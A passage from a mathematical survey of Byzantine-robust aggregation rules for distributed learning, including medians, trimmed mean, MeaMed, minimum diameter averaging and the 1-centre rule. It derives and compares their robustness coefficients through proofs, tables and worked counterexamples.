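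The loss comes from combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. The single-coordinate bound is tight only if roughly half of the honest values lie at each end of the range. A coordinate split in half contributes w_k²/4 to the variance, and the total variance is at most D²/2. If every coordinate were split in half, the diagonal would be at most √2 · D for any d.

### The 2022 bound for the geometric median

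Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain

λ = 1 + (n − f)/√((n − 2f)n)

They compare the output with g, the geometric median of the honest inputs alone. Both g and the honest mean lie in the convex hull of S, where no two points are more than D apart, and this accounts for the 1. The second term bounds how far f additional inputs can move the geometric median from g.

 The balance of unit vectors shows why the limit exists.

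Suppose all honest inputs lie within a distance r of some centre c, and the output is at a distance t > r from c. Seen from the output, every honest input lies in nearly the same direction as c, and its unit vector has a component of at least √(1 − r²/t²) towards c. The n − f honest unit vectors together contribute at least (n − f)√(1 − r²/t²), and the f Byzantine ones can cancel at most f. Balance therefore requires

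(n − f)·√(1 − r²/t²) ≤ f,  which means  t ≤ r · (n − f)/√((n − 2f)n)

With c = g, the radius r is at most D, and this gives the second term.

The result contains neither d nor a factor that grows with n at a fixed Byzantine share. With n = 25 and f = 5 it is about 2.03. It never falls below 2, partly because the argument uses g as the centre. The balance argument works for any centre, including the honest mean, which is also within D of every honest input. Choosing c = x̄_S removes the 1 and leaves λ = (n − f)/√((n − 2f)n), or about 1.03 for the same n and f. This coefficient is calculated from the argument above and is not the published one.

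### A bound on κ that does not depend on the dimension

The 2023 proof by Allouah and colleagues is shorter. Let z be the geometric median of all inputs, let t = ‖z − x̄_S‖ be the error, and let rᵢ = ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖ be the distance of input i from the honest mean. The triangle inequality gives two lower bounds on the distance from z to an input:

- For i in S, ‖z − xᵢ‖ ≥ t − rᵢ.
- For i outside S, ‖z − xᵢ‖ ≥ rᵢ − t.

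There are n − f inequalities of the first type and f of the second. Adding them all up gives

Σ_all ‖z − xᵢ‖ ≥ (n − 2f)·t + Σ_outside rᵢ − Σ_S rᵢ

Since z minimises the total distance, the left-hand side is at most the total distance from the honest mean, which is Σ_outside rᵢ + Σ_S rᵢ. The terms for the inputs outside S now cancel, so it makes no difference how far away the Byzantine inputs are. What remains is

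t ≤ 2/(n − 2f) · Σ_S rᵢ

The sum is n − f times the average honest distance from the mean. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which here is the variance V. Squaring both sides therefore gives

t² ≤ 4·((n − f)/(n − 2f))² · V

and the coefficient is κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))². It is close to 4 when f/n is small, and about 7.1 for n = 25 and f = 5.

For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the ordinary median has the same κ. As noted earlier, a κ for single numbers carries over to rules that treat each coordinate separately. With V_k for the variance of S in coordinate k,

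‖CWMed − x̄_S‖² = Σ_k (error in coordinate k)² ≤ Σ_k κV_k = κV

The coordinate-wise median therefore has the same κ in any number of dimensions. This relies on measuring spread by squared distances, which add up over coordinates. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* instead uses the average distance, which does not add up this way, and its coefficient for the coordinate-wise median again contains √d.

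The conversion λ = √(κ/2) turns the 2023 result into λ = √2 · (n − f)/(n − 2f) for both medians. For n = 100 and a large d, the published results compare as follows:

| f | Coordinate-wise median, 2022 λ | Geometric median, 2022 λ | Both medians, λ from the 2023 κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 2.01 | 1.59 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 2.11 | 2.47 |
| 49 | 14.0 | 4.61 | 36.1 |

The 2023 proof is a large improvement for the coordinate-wise median, except when almost half of the workers are Byzantine. For the geometric median, the 2022 bound is already better than the 2023 bound at f = 30.

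### An example that limits both medians

None of these coefficients approaches zero when f/n approaches zero, although the lower bounds f/(n − f) and f/(n − 2f) do. Allouah and colleagues show that better proofs cannot close this gap, using a general version of the earlier example −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 in which half of the honest workers send −1, while the other half and all the Byzantine workers send +1.

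As before, the honest mean is 0, the honest variance is 1 and the median is +1, so κ ≥ 1. The honest diameter is 2, so λ ≥ 1/2. Both bounds also hold for the geometric median, because the inputs are single numbers and the two medians coincide. One Byzantine worker is enough for any even number of honest workers. If the number is odd, the honest workers cannot split evenly and the bounds are slightly lower, but κ is still at least 1/3.

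With 1,000 honest workers and one Byzantine worker, the lower bounds for an arbitrary rule are about 0.001, so neither median is order-optimal. Even the plain average does far better on these inputs, with an output of 1/1,001.

This happens because every input pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, whatever its distance. At any point between −1 and +1, 501 inputs pull to the right and 500 to the left, so the output moves to +1. In an average, the pull grows with distance, so a slight shift from 0 restores the balance. The constant pull protects a median from a distant Byzantine input, but it also means that a single ordinary-looking input can determine the output when the inputs are almost evenly split.

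The size of this effect depends on how the honest inputs are spaced near the middle. If the 1,000 honest values are evenly spaced from −1 to +1, one Byzantine input moves the median by only about 0.001. It can move the median much further when there is a large gap in the middle, for instance because two groups of workers hold different kinds of data.

For the coordinate-wise median, a short calculation gives the exact coefficient κ* when n is odd, which Bareilles and colleagues had left open. Consider single numbers, and suppose the median exceeds the honest mean by t. Let q be the number of members of S that are at least as large as the median. Their deviations from the honest mean add up to at least qt, so the deviations of the other n − f − q members must add up to −qt or less. The variance is smallest when the deviations within each group are equal, so

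V ≥ (1/(n − f)) · (qt² + (qt)²/(n − f − q)) = t² · q/(n − f − q)

At least (n + 1)/2 of all inputs are no smaller than the median, so q ≥ (n + 1)/2 − f. Substituting this gives

t²/V ≤ (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1)

The case of a median below the mean is symmetrical, and summing over coordinates extends the bound to vectors. An arrangement of inputs that Bareilles and colleagues used for Krum shows that the bound is exact. Let (n − 1)/2 inputs be 0 and the rest 1, and let S contain all the zeros. The median is then 1, and the ratio of squared error to variance equals the bound.

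For n = 101, the exact values compare with the published bound and the smallest κ that any rule can have as follows:

| f | Exact κ* of the coordinate-wise median | Published κ (2023) | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.08 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 5.05 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 50 | 10,404 | 50 |

With one Byzantine worker, the coordinate-wise median's κ is about a hundred times the lower bound, but with the largest possible number of Byzantine workers, no rule has a smaller κ. The same example shows that the geometric median's κ* is at least as large as the exact values in the table.

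The weakness at small f is the one worth fixing, because most systems expect few Byzantine workers. One fix is to average each input with its nearest neighbours before taking the median. Another is to discard the extreme values and average the rest instead of taking the median.

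## Trimmed mean and mean-around-median (MeaMed)

The trimmed mean and mean-around-median (MeaMed) also handle each coordinate separately, but they average values instead of returning the median. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the other n − 2f. MeaMed averages the n − f values nearest the median, including the median itself if it is one of the inputs. Unlike the two medians, both rules need a value for f. With f = 0 they reduce to the plain average, and with f = (n − 1)/2 the trimmed mean is the ordinary median.

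Take the honest inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6 again, with mean 4, and a Byzantine input of 54. The trimmed mean drops 2 and 54 and returns (3 + 5 + 6)/3 ≈ 4.67. For MeaMed, the median is 5 and the value farthest from it is 54, so the output is the average of the other four, which is exactly 4. Other Byzantine inputs give:

| Fifth input | Trimmed mean | MeaMed |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| 7.9 | 4.67 | 5.48 |
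| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.53 |
| −516 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

An extreme Byzantine value does not harm MeaMed in this example, but a moderate one does. The Byzantine input 7.9 is 2.9 from the median, while the honest input 2 is 3 away, so MeaMed keeps 7.9 and drops 2. The trimmed mean returns 4.67 for every fifth input of 6 or more. It always discards one value at each end, which protects it against subtle attacks but makes it somewhat less accurate when the attack is obvious.

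Like the median, the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest inputs, but MeaMed can leave it. If four honest workers send −1, 0, 0 and 0 and a Byzantine worker sends 0.9, MeaMed drops the −1 and returns 0.9/4 = 0.225, which is larger than every honest input.

MeaMed needs a rule for breaking ties. For the inputs 1, 4 and 7 with f = 1, the values 1 and 7 are equally far from the median, and MeaMed can keep only one of them. Keeping 1 gives an output of 2.5, and keeping 7 gives 5.5. ByzFL's *Meamed*, the documentation of the rule in a Python library, shows an output of 2.5 for this case, so the software keeps 1. The guarantees below hold for either choice.

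Both rules avoid the medians' weakness at small f. In the earlier example, 500 honest workers are at −1, another 500 are at +1 and one Byzantine worker is at +1. The honest mean is 0 and the median is 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 1/999, or about 0.001. MeaMed drops one of the −1s and returns 0.002.

### Origins in 2018

Trimming is an old technique in statistics. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, applied it to training with Byzantine workers. They assume that each of n workers holds N data points from one common distribution, and they study the error in the learned parameters. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the number of parameters, they show that for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum) no algorithm can have an error below

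(f/n) · 1/√N + 1/√(nN)

The factor 1/√N is the noise in one worker's gradient. The error from Byzantine workers is proportional to their share of the workers, and the remaining noise shrinks as the number of workers grows. Gradient descent with the trimmed mean achieves this rate. The bound for the coordinate-wise median adds a 1/N term, which matters when many workers each have little data. With 1,000 workers, 100 data points per worker and no attack, 1/√(nN) is about 0.003 and 1/N is 0.01.

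Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) introduced MeaMed in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, describing it as a trimmed average centred at the median. They designed it for attacks that can corrupt different workers in different coordinates. Their proof uses the criterion of Blanchard and colleagues, which limits the gradient noise. For n = 25 and f = 5, the noise must have a standard deviation below about 1/14 of the gradient's length. The same paper's condition for the coordinate-wise median allows up to about 1/4.5, so by that theory MeaMed is less robust than the median alone.

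In training runs with 20 workers and no attack, Xie and colleagues found that MeaMed performed like the plain average, while the coordinate-wise median converged slightly more slowly. They also note that MeaMed needs only linear extra time once the median is known, so its total running time is proportional to nd on average. The trimmed mean can match this because the server can find the two cut-off values in each coordinate without a full sort.

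### The trimmed mean's λ

Farhadkhani and colleagues derived values of λ for both rules in 2022. The proof for the trimmed mean starts with scalar inputs. Let y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … be the n − f members of S in order, and let T be the trimmed mean of all n inputs.

1. The j-th smallest of all inputs is at most yⱼ, because adding numbers to a list can only lower its j-th smallest entry.
2. The (j + f)-th smallest of all inputs is at least yⱼ, because at most j − 1 members of S and f other inputs lie below yⱼ.
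3. T averages the inputs ranked f + 1 to n − f. It is therefore at least L, the average of the n − 2f smallest members of S, and at most U, the average of the n − 2f largest.

For honest values 2, 3, 5 and 6 with f = 1, the limits are L = 10/3 and U = 14/3. Both appear in the table above, so a Byzantine worker can push the trimmed mean to either limit but not past it.

It remains to compare L and U with the honest mean. Let w again be the range of S. The honest mean combines n − 2f values that average L with f larger ones, none of which exceeds L + w. Hence

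x̄_S ≤ L + f·w/(n − f) ≤ T + f·w/(n − f)

The same argument with U bounds the error in the other direction. For single numbers, w is the diameter, so the trimmed mean has λ = f/(n − f). This equals the lower bound for all rules, so no rule has a smaller λ in one dimension.

For vectors, the errors in the d coordinates combine as they do for the coordinate-wise median, and the factor Δ enters again:

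λ = fΔ/(n − f),  where Δ = min(2√(n − f), √d)

### MeaMed's λ

The proof of MeaMed's bound also starts with single numbers. Since f < n/2, the median lies within the range of S, so every member of S is within w of it. S has n − f members, so the n − f values nearest the median are also within w of it, even if some are Byzantine.

Let C be the set of inputs that MeaMed keeps. C and S have the same size, and at most f inputs lie outside S, so C differs from S by at most f replacements. The error is

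MeaMed − x̄_S = (1/(n − f)) · (sum of inputs in C but not S − sum of inputs in S but not C)

Each replacement swaps one value within w of the median for another such value, possibly on the opposite side, so it changes the sum by at most 2w. With at most f replacements, λ = 2f/(n − f) for single numbers. Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain λ = 2fΔ/(n − f) for vectors.

The factor 2 is necessary. Suppose f honest workers send −1, the other n − 2f honest workers send 0, and the f Byzantine workers send a number just below +1. The median is 0. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to it than the −1s, so MeaMed drops the −1s and averages the rest. Its output is just below f/(n − f), while the honest mean is −f/(n − f). The error can therefore be arbitrarily close to 2f/(n − f), with an honest diameter of 1.

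On the same inputs, the trimmed mean discards the values at both ends and returns 0, with half MeaMed's error. MeaMed's λ in one dimension is therefore exactly twice the trimmed mean's.

### The 2023 proof of the trimmed mean's κ

Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is (f, κ)-robust with

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

As for the median, it is enough to prove this for single numbers. Let I be the set of the n − 2f inputs that the trimmed mean keeps. The deviations xᵢ − x̄_S add up to zero over S, so subtracting that sum changes nothing, and the inputs in both I and S cancel:

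T − x̄_S = (1/(n − 2f)) · (Σ_{I, not S} (xᵢ − x̄_S) − Σ_{S, not I} (xᵢ − x̄_S))

The sum over "I, not S" covers the Byzantine values that the rule wrongly keeps, of which there are at most f. The sum over "S, not I" covers the honest values that it discards, of which there are at most 2f. The square of a sum of m terms is at most m times the sum of their squares, so with 3f terms in total

(T − x̄_S)² ≤ 3f/(n − 2f)² · (Σ_{I, not S} (xᵢ − x̄_S)² + Σ_{S, not I} (xᵢ − x̄_S)²)

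The variance of S bounds the squared deviations of the honest values but does not directly bound those of the Byzantine values. The proof therefore matches each Byzantine value the rule keeps to a discarded honest value at least as far from the honest mean.

Suppose the rule keeps q Byzantine values. At most f − q of the f values dropped at the top of the list are then Byzantine, so at least q are honest. The same holds at the bottom. Each kept Byzantine value can therefore be paired with a different honest value at each end. The kept value lies between its two honest values, so it is no farther from the honest mean than the farther of them, and the proof matches it to that one.

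For example, suppose the honest inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the Byzantine input is 5.5. The rule keeps 3, 5 and 5.5. The Byzantine value is 1.5 away from the honest mean of 4, while the discarded honest values, 2 and 6, are each 2 away.

No two kept values may share a partner, or the proof would count some honest deviations twice. The published argument requires only that no two kept values have the same pair of partners, which is slightly too weak because two different pairs can share a member. This is easy to fix because each end has at least q honest values, so the partners at each end can all be distinct.

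The matching bounds the sum over wrongly kept values by the sum over discarded honest values, which is at most (n − f)V, where V is the variance of S. The squared error is therefore at most 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² · V, and the coefficient of V is the stated κ in another form.

### The exact κ of the trimmed mean

The limits L and U from the 2022 proof lead to a better constant by a short calculation. Suppose T lies below the honest mean. Its error is then at most t = x̄_S − L. Divide S into its n − 2f smallest values, which average L, and its f largest. The deviations of the smallest values from the honest mean add up to −(n − 2f)t, so those of the largest add up to +(n − 2f)t. For given sums, the squares are smallest when all values within a group are equal, which gives

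V ≥ (1/(n − f)) · ((n − 2f)t² + (n − 2f)²t²/f) = t² · (n − 2f)/f

The squared error is therefore at most f/(n − 2f) · V. By symmetry, the same bound holds when T is above the honest mean, and summing over coordinates extends the result to vectors of any dimension.

This equals the lower bound that holds for every rule, so the trimmed mean has the smallest possible coefficient, κ* = f/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues had left this value open.

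The published κ is larger than the exact value by a factor of 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). This factor is a little over 6 when few workers are Byzantine, but it is 306 when n = 101 and f = 50. The published bound is therefore enough to prove the rule order-optimal only if the Byzantine share is bounded away from one half, which Allouah and colleagues assume when they make this claim. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) repeats the 2023 proof and its factor of 6. Substituting the exact value would tighten any training bound that includes this κ.

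### Averaging the inputs nearest a pivot

MeaMed's κ follows from a lemma that Allouah and colleagues proved for a different purpose, the analysis of nearest-neighbour mixing. Choose any point μ, the pivot, and let y be the average of the n − f inputs nearest to it. Then for every S of size n − f,

‖y − x̄_S‖² ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_S ‖xᵢ − μ‖²

The proof has four steps. Let N be the set of the n − f inputs nearest μ.

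1. N and S have the same size and differ by at most f replacements. Inputs in both sets cancel, so (n − f)(y − x̄_S) is the sum of the inputs in N but not S minus the sum of those in S but not N.
2. Both sums have the same number of terms, so subtracting μ from every term leaves the difference unchanged.
3. There are at most 2f terms in total. The squared length of their combined sum is at most 2f times the sum of their squared distances from μ.
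4. The squared distances over S but not N add up to at most Σ_S ‖xᵢ − μ‖². Those over N but not S add up to at most the total over N, which cannot exceed the total over S, because N contains the nearest inputs. Together they are at most twice the total over S.

Dividing by (n − f)² gives the lemma. The lemma holds for any pivot μ, but the bound is useful only if μ is fairly close to the honest inputs. The average squared distance from μ to the inputs in S is V + ‖μ − x̄_S‖². If μ is the output of a rule with coefficient κ, this distance is at most (1 + κ)V, so the new average has a coefficient of at most 4f/(n − f) · (1 + κ). When f/n is small, this coefficient is small even if κ is fairly large, because the factor 4f/(n − f) shrinks with f.

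Allouah and colleagues give no κ for MeaMed, but in a single coordinate MeaMed is precisely this procedure with the median as the pivot. Applying the lemma to each coordinate and adding the results gives

κ(MeaMed) ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (1 + κ(median))

With the published κ for the median, n = 101 and f = 10, this is about 2.7. The exact coefficient from the previous section, (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n, gives a simpler and smaller result:

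κ(MeaMed) ≤ 8f/(n − 2f + 1)

For the same n and f this is 0.98. The example with −1, 0 and +1 provides a limit from below. Its honest variance is p(1 − p) with p = f/(n − f), and the squared error approaches 4p², so κ* is at least 4p/(1 − p) = 4f/(n − 2f). That is four times the trimmed mean's coefficient. For n = 101:

| f | Trimmed mean, exact κ* | Trimmed mean, published κ (2023) | MeaMed, limits on κ* | Median, exact κ* |
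|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.040 to 0.080 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.49 to 0.98 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 0.49 | 4.4 | 1.96 to 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 50 | 50 | 15,300 | 200 | 50 |

MeaMed improves on the median when fewer than about one input in eight is Byzantine. When about one in four or more are, its worst case is worse than the median's, because it keeps so many well-placed Byzantine values that averaging adds more error than it removes.

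*Fault Tolerant ML* (Dahan and Levy, 2024) proves a closely related bound for whole vectors. Its method starts from the output of any robust rule and averages the n − f input vectors nearest to it. The resulting coefficient is 16(f/n)(1 + c), where c is the coefficient of the starting rule. For single numbers with the median as the starting rule, this method is MeaMed, so the theorem also implies a κ for MeaMed after adding up coordinates. The pivot lemma gives a smaller constant, since 4f/(n − f) is less than 8f/n whenever f < n/2. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) extends the method to inputs with unequal weights, replacing 16 with 60 and f/n with the Byzantine share of the total weight.

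The version for whole vectors needs only one distance per input and one sort, so Dahan and Levy give its additional computation as O(nd + n log n). It also avoids keeping a worker's value in one coordinate and dropping it in the next, as MeaMed may do.

### The limit in high dimension

The trimmed mean has the best possible κ in every dimension, but its λ is optimal only in one dimension. The published λ contains a factor Δ, which a tighter proof could not remove entirely.

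The following example has n = 7 and f = 2. Each of the five honest vectors has two 1s, shifted by one place from one vector to the next, and both Byzantine vectors are zero.

| Input | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Coord. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
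| Byzantine 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Byzantine 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coordinate contains two 1s and five 0s. The trimmed mean drops the two largest values, which are the 1s. The median is 0, and the five values nearest to it are the 0s, so MeaMed also drops the 1s. Both rules return the zero vector, but the honest mean is 0.4 in every coordinate.

In general there are n − f coordinates, each with f honest 1s in the same cyclic pattern. The honest mean is f/(n − f) in each coordinate, so the error is

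√(n − f) · f/(n − f) = f/√(n − f)

Each honest vector has f ones. Two of them differ in at most 2f coordinates, so the diameter is at most √(2f). Dividing the error by the diameter gives

λ ≥ √(f/(2(n − f)))

This holds for both rules. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, it is about 0.022, while the lower bound for any rule is 0.001.

The exact κ provides a nearly matching limit from above. The conversion λ = √(κ/2) gives λ ≤ √(f/(2(n − 2f))) for the trimmed mean in any number of dimensions. For n = 100 and a large d:

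| f | 2022 λ of the trimmed mean | λ from the exact κ | Cyclic example | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 7.2 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

In high dimension, the trimmed mean's λ therefore grows as √(f/n) rather than f/n when f/n is small. The 2022 bound is too pessimistic, for the same reason as with the coordinate-wise median, but no tighter bound can recover the one-dimensional rate. For n = 100 and f = 10, the bound from κ is already better than f√d/(n − f) at d = 6.

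The error in the cyclic example also lies in a direction in which the honest workers agree completely. The coordinates of every honest vector sum to f, but the output's coordinates sum to 0. A rule that aggregated these sums would receive n − f identical values from the honest workers and return f. The trimmed mean processes each coordinate separately, so it doesn't use this agreement.

The variance criterion does not penalise this failure much, because it compares the error with the honest variance summed over all directions. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the largest honest variance along any single direction, which can be as small as 1/d of that sum. The trimmed mean's guarantee in that paper therefore has an extra factor of d in its heterogeneity term, so whether the rule is optimal depends on the criterion.

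For MeaMed, combining the cyclic pattern with the −1, 0, +1 example doubles the error. In each of n − f coordinates, f honest vectors hold −1, following the cyclic pattern, the other honest vectors hold 0, and every Byzantine vector holds a value just below +1. The error per coordinate approaches 2f/(n − f) and the honest diameter is still at most √(2f), so λ is at least √(2f/(n − f)). The bound on κ implies that λ is at most 2√(f/(n − 2f + 1)) for odd n, so MeaMed's λ also grows as √(f/n).

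The Byzantine inputs in this last example are easy to recognise as whole vectors. With n = 101 and f = 10, each is about 11 away from every honest vector, while no two honest vectors are more than about 4.5 apart. MeaMed keeps the Byzantine inputs in every coordinate because their distance from the honest vectors is not apparent in any single coordinate.

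## Minimum diameter averaging (MDA) and faster substitutes

Minimum diameter averaging (MDA) judges whole vectors instead of single coordinates. Among all sets of n − f inputs it finds the one with the smallest diameter, and it returns the average of that set:

MDA(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ xᵢ over i in C,  where C has the smallest diameter of all sets of size n − f

MDA defeats the last attack on MeaMed, in which every Byzantine vector is far from all the honest ones. Any set of n − f inputs includes at least one honest vector, so a set that also includes a Byzantine vector has a much larger diameter than the honest set. MDA therefore drops all the Byzantine vectors and returns exactly the honest mean.

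For single numbers, the chosen set is always a run of neighbours in sorted order. If the honest inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 6, MDA discards a Byzantine input of 54 or 7.9 and returns 4. If the Byzantine input is 6.9, the run from 3 to 6.9 is slightly narrower than the run from 2 to 6, so MDA drops the 2 instead and returns about 5.2.

Ties are possible, as with MeaMed, but they do not affect the guarantees. In the example in ByzFL's *Minimum Diameter Averaging (MDA)*, which uses three evenly spaced vectors and f = 1, MDA returns the average of the first two.

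### Origins

Farhadkhani and colleagues and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) both credit the rule to a 1985 paper by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw, and its use against Byzantine workers to El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault in 2018. The credit to Rousseeuw may be more for the idea than for the exact rule, since Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, in *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, trace a different estimator to his papers of that period. That estimator is the centre of the smallest-volume ellipsoid that covers at least h of the n points.

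Both methods rely on the most tightly packed majority, but MDA measures tightness by diameter and the other by the volume of an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid, unlike a diameter, can stretch to fit coordinates with different scales. But the ellipsoid method needs more points than coordinates, because if d ≥ n, all the points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace and an ellipsoid containing them can have zero volume. MDA uses only the distances between pairs of inputs, so it works for any d.

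The first guarantee for MDA used the 2017 criterion of Blanchard and colleagues, which limits the gradient noise. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates this limit as a standard deviation below (n − f)/(√8 · f) times the gradient's length. For n = 25 and f = 5, that is about 1.4 times the length. Krum's limit in the same case is about one eleventh of the length, so MDA tolerates roughly fifteen times as much noise.

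### Why λ is 2f/(n − f)

Farhadkhani and colleagues compare the chosen set C with an arbitrary set S of n − f inputs, whose diameter is D.

1. As with MeaMed, C differs from S by at most f replacements. The error is therefore at most f/(n − f) times the largest distance between a dropped member of S and a wrongly kept input from outside S.
2. C and S share at least n − 2f inputs. Since f < n/2, there is at least one shared input, x_k.
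3. A wrongly kept input lies in C, so it is at most one diameter of C away from x_k. A dropped input lies in S, so it is at most D away from x_k.
4. C has the smallest diameter of all sets of its size, so its diameter is at most D. The two inputs are therefore at most 2D apart.

MDA achieves λ = 2f/(n − f), which is twice the lower bound for any rule and does not depend on the dimension. For n = 25 and f = 5, λ is 0.5. It stays below 1, the value for copying one honest worker, as long as fewer than a third of the inputs are Byzantine.

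This coefficient is tight. In the −1, 0, +1 configuration that gave MeaMed its largest error, the zeros and the Byzantine inputs together have a slightly smaller diameter than the honest inputs. MDA therefore keeps the same inputs as MeaMed, and its error also comes arbitrarily close to 2f/(n − f) times the honest diameter.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for machines that exchange vectors without a central server. As the number of machines grows and the Byzantine share shrinks to zero, MDA's constant is at most 3/2 times the best constant any algorithm can achieve in that setting.

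### One honest outlier

MDA does much worse when its error is measured against the variance. The conversion from λ gives κ ≤ 2(n − f)λ² = 8f²/(n − f), which grows with n if the Byzantine share stays fixed. Farhadkhani and colleagues' training bound for MDA contains the same term, f²/(n − f). A calculation shows that the growth does not come from a loose conversion.

Let ε be a tiny positive number, and take these inputs:

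- f Byzantine inputs at −1
- n − 2f honest inputs at 0
- f − 1 honest inputs at ε
- one honest input at 1 + 2ε

The honest set has diameter 1 + 2ε. The Byzantine inputs and the zeros also number n − f, and their diameter is 1. Every other set of that size has a diameter of at least 1 + ε, so MDA keeps all f Byzantine inputs and returns −f/(n − f). As ε shrinks, the honest mean approaches 1/(n − f) and the honest variance approaches (n − f − 1)/(n − f)². The ratio of squared error to variance approaches

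(f + 1)²/(n − f − 1)

This is about 1.4 for n = 100 and f = 10, and about 11 for n = 1,000 and f = 100. The trimmed mean has κ* = 0.125 in both cases.

A single unusual honest worker, like the hospital mentioned earlier, can cause this. It sets the diameter of the honest set, and every Byzantine input can then lie that far from the rest on the opposite side. One outlier among many adds little to the variance, so the error is large relative to the variance.

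The output in this example is also below every honest input. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) notes more generally that MDA's output can leave the convex hull of the honest inputs, and even the smallest axis-aligned box containing them. The outputs of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean never leave that box.

With two honest outliers the damage roughly doubles. Put one honest input at −1, one at +1, n − 2f − 1 at 0 and f − 1 just below 0, with all f Byzantine inputs just below 2. MDA now drops the honest inputs below 0 and keeps every Byzantine one. The error approaches (2f + 1)/(n − f) and the variance approaches 2/(n − f), so

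κ*(MDA) ≥ (2f + 1)²/(2(n − f))

A sharper upper bound nearly meets this. Each wrongly kept input is within D of every shared input, and D is at most √(2(n − f)V), where V is the variance of S. The shared input closest to the honest mean is at most √((n − f)V/(n − 2f)) from it. The distances of the dropped honest inputs from the mean add up to at most √(f(n − f)V). Adding the three contributions, dividing by n − f and squaring gives

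κ*(MDA) ≤ (√2 · f + f/√(n − 2f) + √f)²/(n − f)

For n = 100 and f = 10, κ* is therefore between 2.4 and 3.8. For large n and a fixed Byzantine share, both bounds approach 2f²/(n − f), a quarter of the upper bound from the conversion.

### The cost of the search

The obvious way to compute MDA is to measure all the pairwise distances, which takes time proportional to n²d, and then check every way of leaving out f inputs. There are 2,380 ways for n = 17 and f = 4, but about 5 × 10²⁰ for n = 100 and f = 20. At a billion checks per second, the second would take about 17,000 years. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran MDA only where the number of subsets and the distance computation were both manageable. The largest case in their experiments, with 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, has about 4.5 million subsets.

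The server can find a minimum-diameter subset without checking every subset. Call a pair of inputs long if they are more than r apart. Some set of n − f inputs has a diameter of at most r exactly when the server can remove every long pair by deleting at most f inputs. At least one input in each long pair must be deleted, so the server picks a long pair, tries deleting each input in turn, and continues from both results. It abandons a branch if a long pair remains after f deletions, which limits the search to about 2ᶠ branches. The smallest possible r is one of the pairwise distances, so a binary search over them finds it in a few tests.

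With n = 100 there are 4,950 distances, and 13 tests are enough. For f = 20, these tests take about 14 million branches in total in the worst case, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. For f = 100, the worst case is about 10³⁰ branches per test, so MDA is again infeasible. Even a feasible search has to run at every training step, which is a good reason to look for a faster substitute.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a variant for their serverless setting that takes time proportional to nd and has nearly the same constant when f is small, but it needs n ≥ 7f + 1.

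### The 1-centre rule

Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, treat aggregation as a search for one cluster among outliers. The 1-centre version of the problem asks for the smallest ball that covers n − f inputs. Finding it exactly is strongly NP-hard, which means that no fast method for all cases is known. They therefore allow only the inputs themselves as centres:

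1. For each input, find the n − f inputs nearest to it, counting the input itself.
2. Record the distance to the farthest of these as the input's radius.
3. Take the input with the smallest radius and average its n − f nearest inputs.

The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible one, and the whole procedure takes time proportional to n²d.

Yi and colleagues prove λ = (2√2 + 1)f/(n − f), or about 3.8f/(n − f). Their proof uses the smallest enclosing ball, but a more direct argument improves the constant to 3. Every member of S has all of S within distance D, so its radius is at most D, and the chosen radius is no larger. A wrongly kept input is therefore at most D from the chosen centre, which is at most D from any shared input, which in turn is at most D from any dropped input. The wrongly kept and dropped inputs are thus at most 3D apart, so λ ≤ 3f/(n − f).

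This bound is nearly tight. Suppose n − 2f honest inputs are at 0 and f are at +1, with one Byzantine input just above −1 and the other f − 1 just above −2. The Byzantine input near −1 has a radius slightly below 1, while every honest input has a radius of 1, so the rule averages the zeros and all the Byzantine inputs. The resulting error is close to (3f − 1)/(n − f).

The variance causes the same trouble as for MDA. Yi and colleagues' bound on κ for the 1-centre rule is

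κ = (8f² + 2f)(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

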